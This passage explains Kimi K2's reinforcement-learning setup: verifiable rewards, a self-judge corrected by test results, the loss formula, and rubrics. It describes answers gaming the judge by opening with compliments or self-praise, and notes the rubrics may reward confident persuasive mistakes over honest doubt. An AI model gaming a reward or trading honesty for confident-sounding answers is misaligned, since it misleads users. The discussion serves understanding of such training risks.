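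For most of its training data, DeepSeek avoided weighing preference against correctness by rewarding them on different prompts. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and scores from the reward models for general requests. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar division at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but there the two kinds of reward were connected.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with verifiable rewards on math, logic, programming and similar tasks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers in pairs and ranked them. The report calls Kimi K2 a critic in this role, but "judge" is clearer because the model chooses between answers. Moonshot first taught it to judge during SFT, using preference datasets. Kimi's website cites research-report writing as an example of a task without a verifiable reward.

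During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with K2's latest answers to the verifiable problems. For example, if the judge preferred a neatly documented program that failed its tests to a plain one that passed, the test results would show that the judge was wrong. The hope is that these corrections will also make it better at judging essays and advice, which can't be tested this way.

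This approach tries to make preference itself depend more on correctness, whereas a correctness condition leaves the preference score unchanged and limits when it counts. The approach also updates the judge as the policy changes, so the judge's assessments are less likely to become outdated than a frozen critic's comments.

Moonshot says that the method improved performance on complex tasks without explicit rewards, but its main results compare the finished model with other developers' models. K2 did well on measures of both task success and human preference. It scored 49.5 on AIME 2025, ahead of the other models in Moonshot's comparison, all tested without extended reasoning. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena after more than 3,000 votes. Testing whether the judge's updates helped would require a second run with a judge that stopped learning, because final scores can't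 isolate the effect of those updates.

K2's training also had safeguards against forgetting and drift. Moonshot mixed in an imitation loss on hand-picked examples, so the policy kept practising good answers of kinds that the current rewards might neglect. For each prompt, the reinforcement learning loss averages

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

over the sampled answers. Here r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, π_old is the previous policy, and τ is a positive constant. The loss is zero when the log of an answer's change in probability equals its advantage over the average divided by τ. With τ at 1, an answer that earned 0.5 more than average should become about 65% more likely. A larger τ makes each change smaller, but because π_old is the previous policy, the changes can still add up over a long run.

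The judge applies written criteria called rubrics, which cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. To block easy ways of getting a favourable judgement, some rules forbid answers from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why they are good. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, a newer method that optimises the policy together with the model that writes the rubrics. It also covers Omni Thinker, which combines rule-based rewards with rubric-based preferences for dialogue and writing.

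Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. The rubrics discourage disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate" and reward a single, decisive recommendation. Updating the judge on math and code may not correct this, because those problems usually have one right answer and sounding confident does not make a correct answer worse. On an open question, the judge could still reward a persuasive mistake more than an honest statement of doubt.
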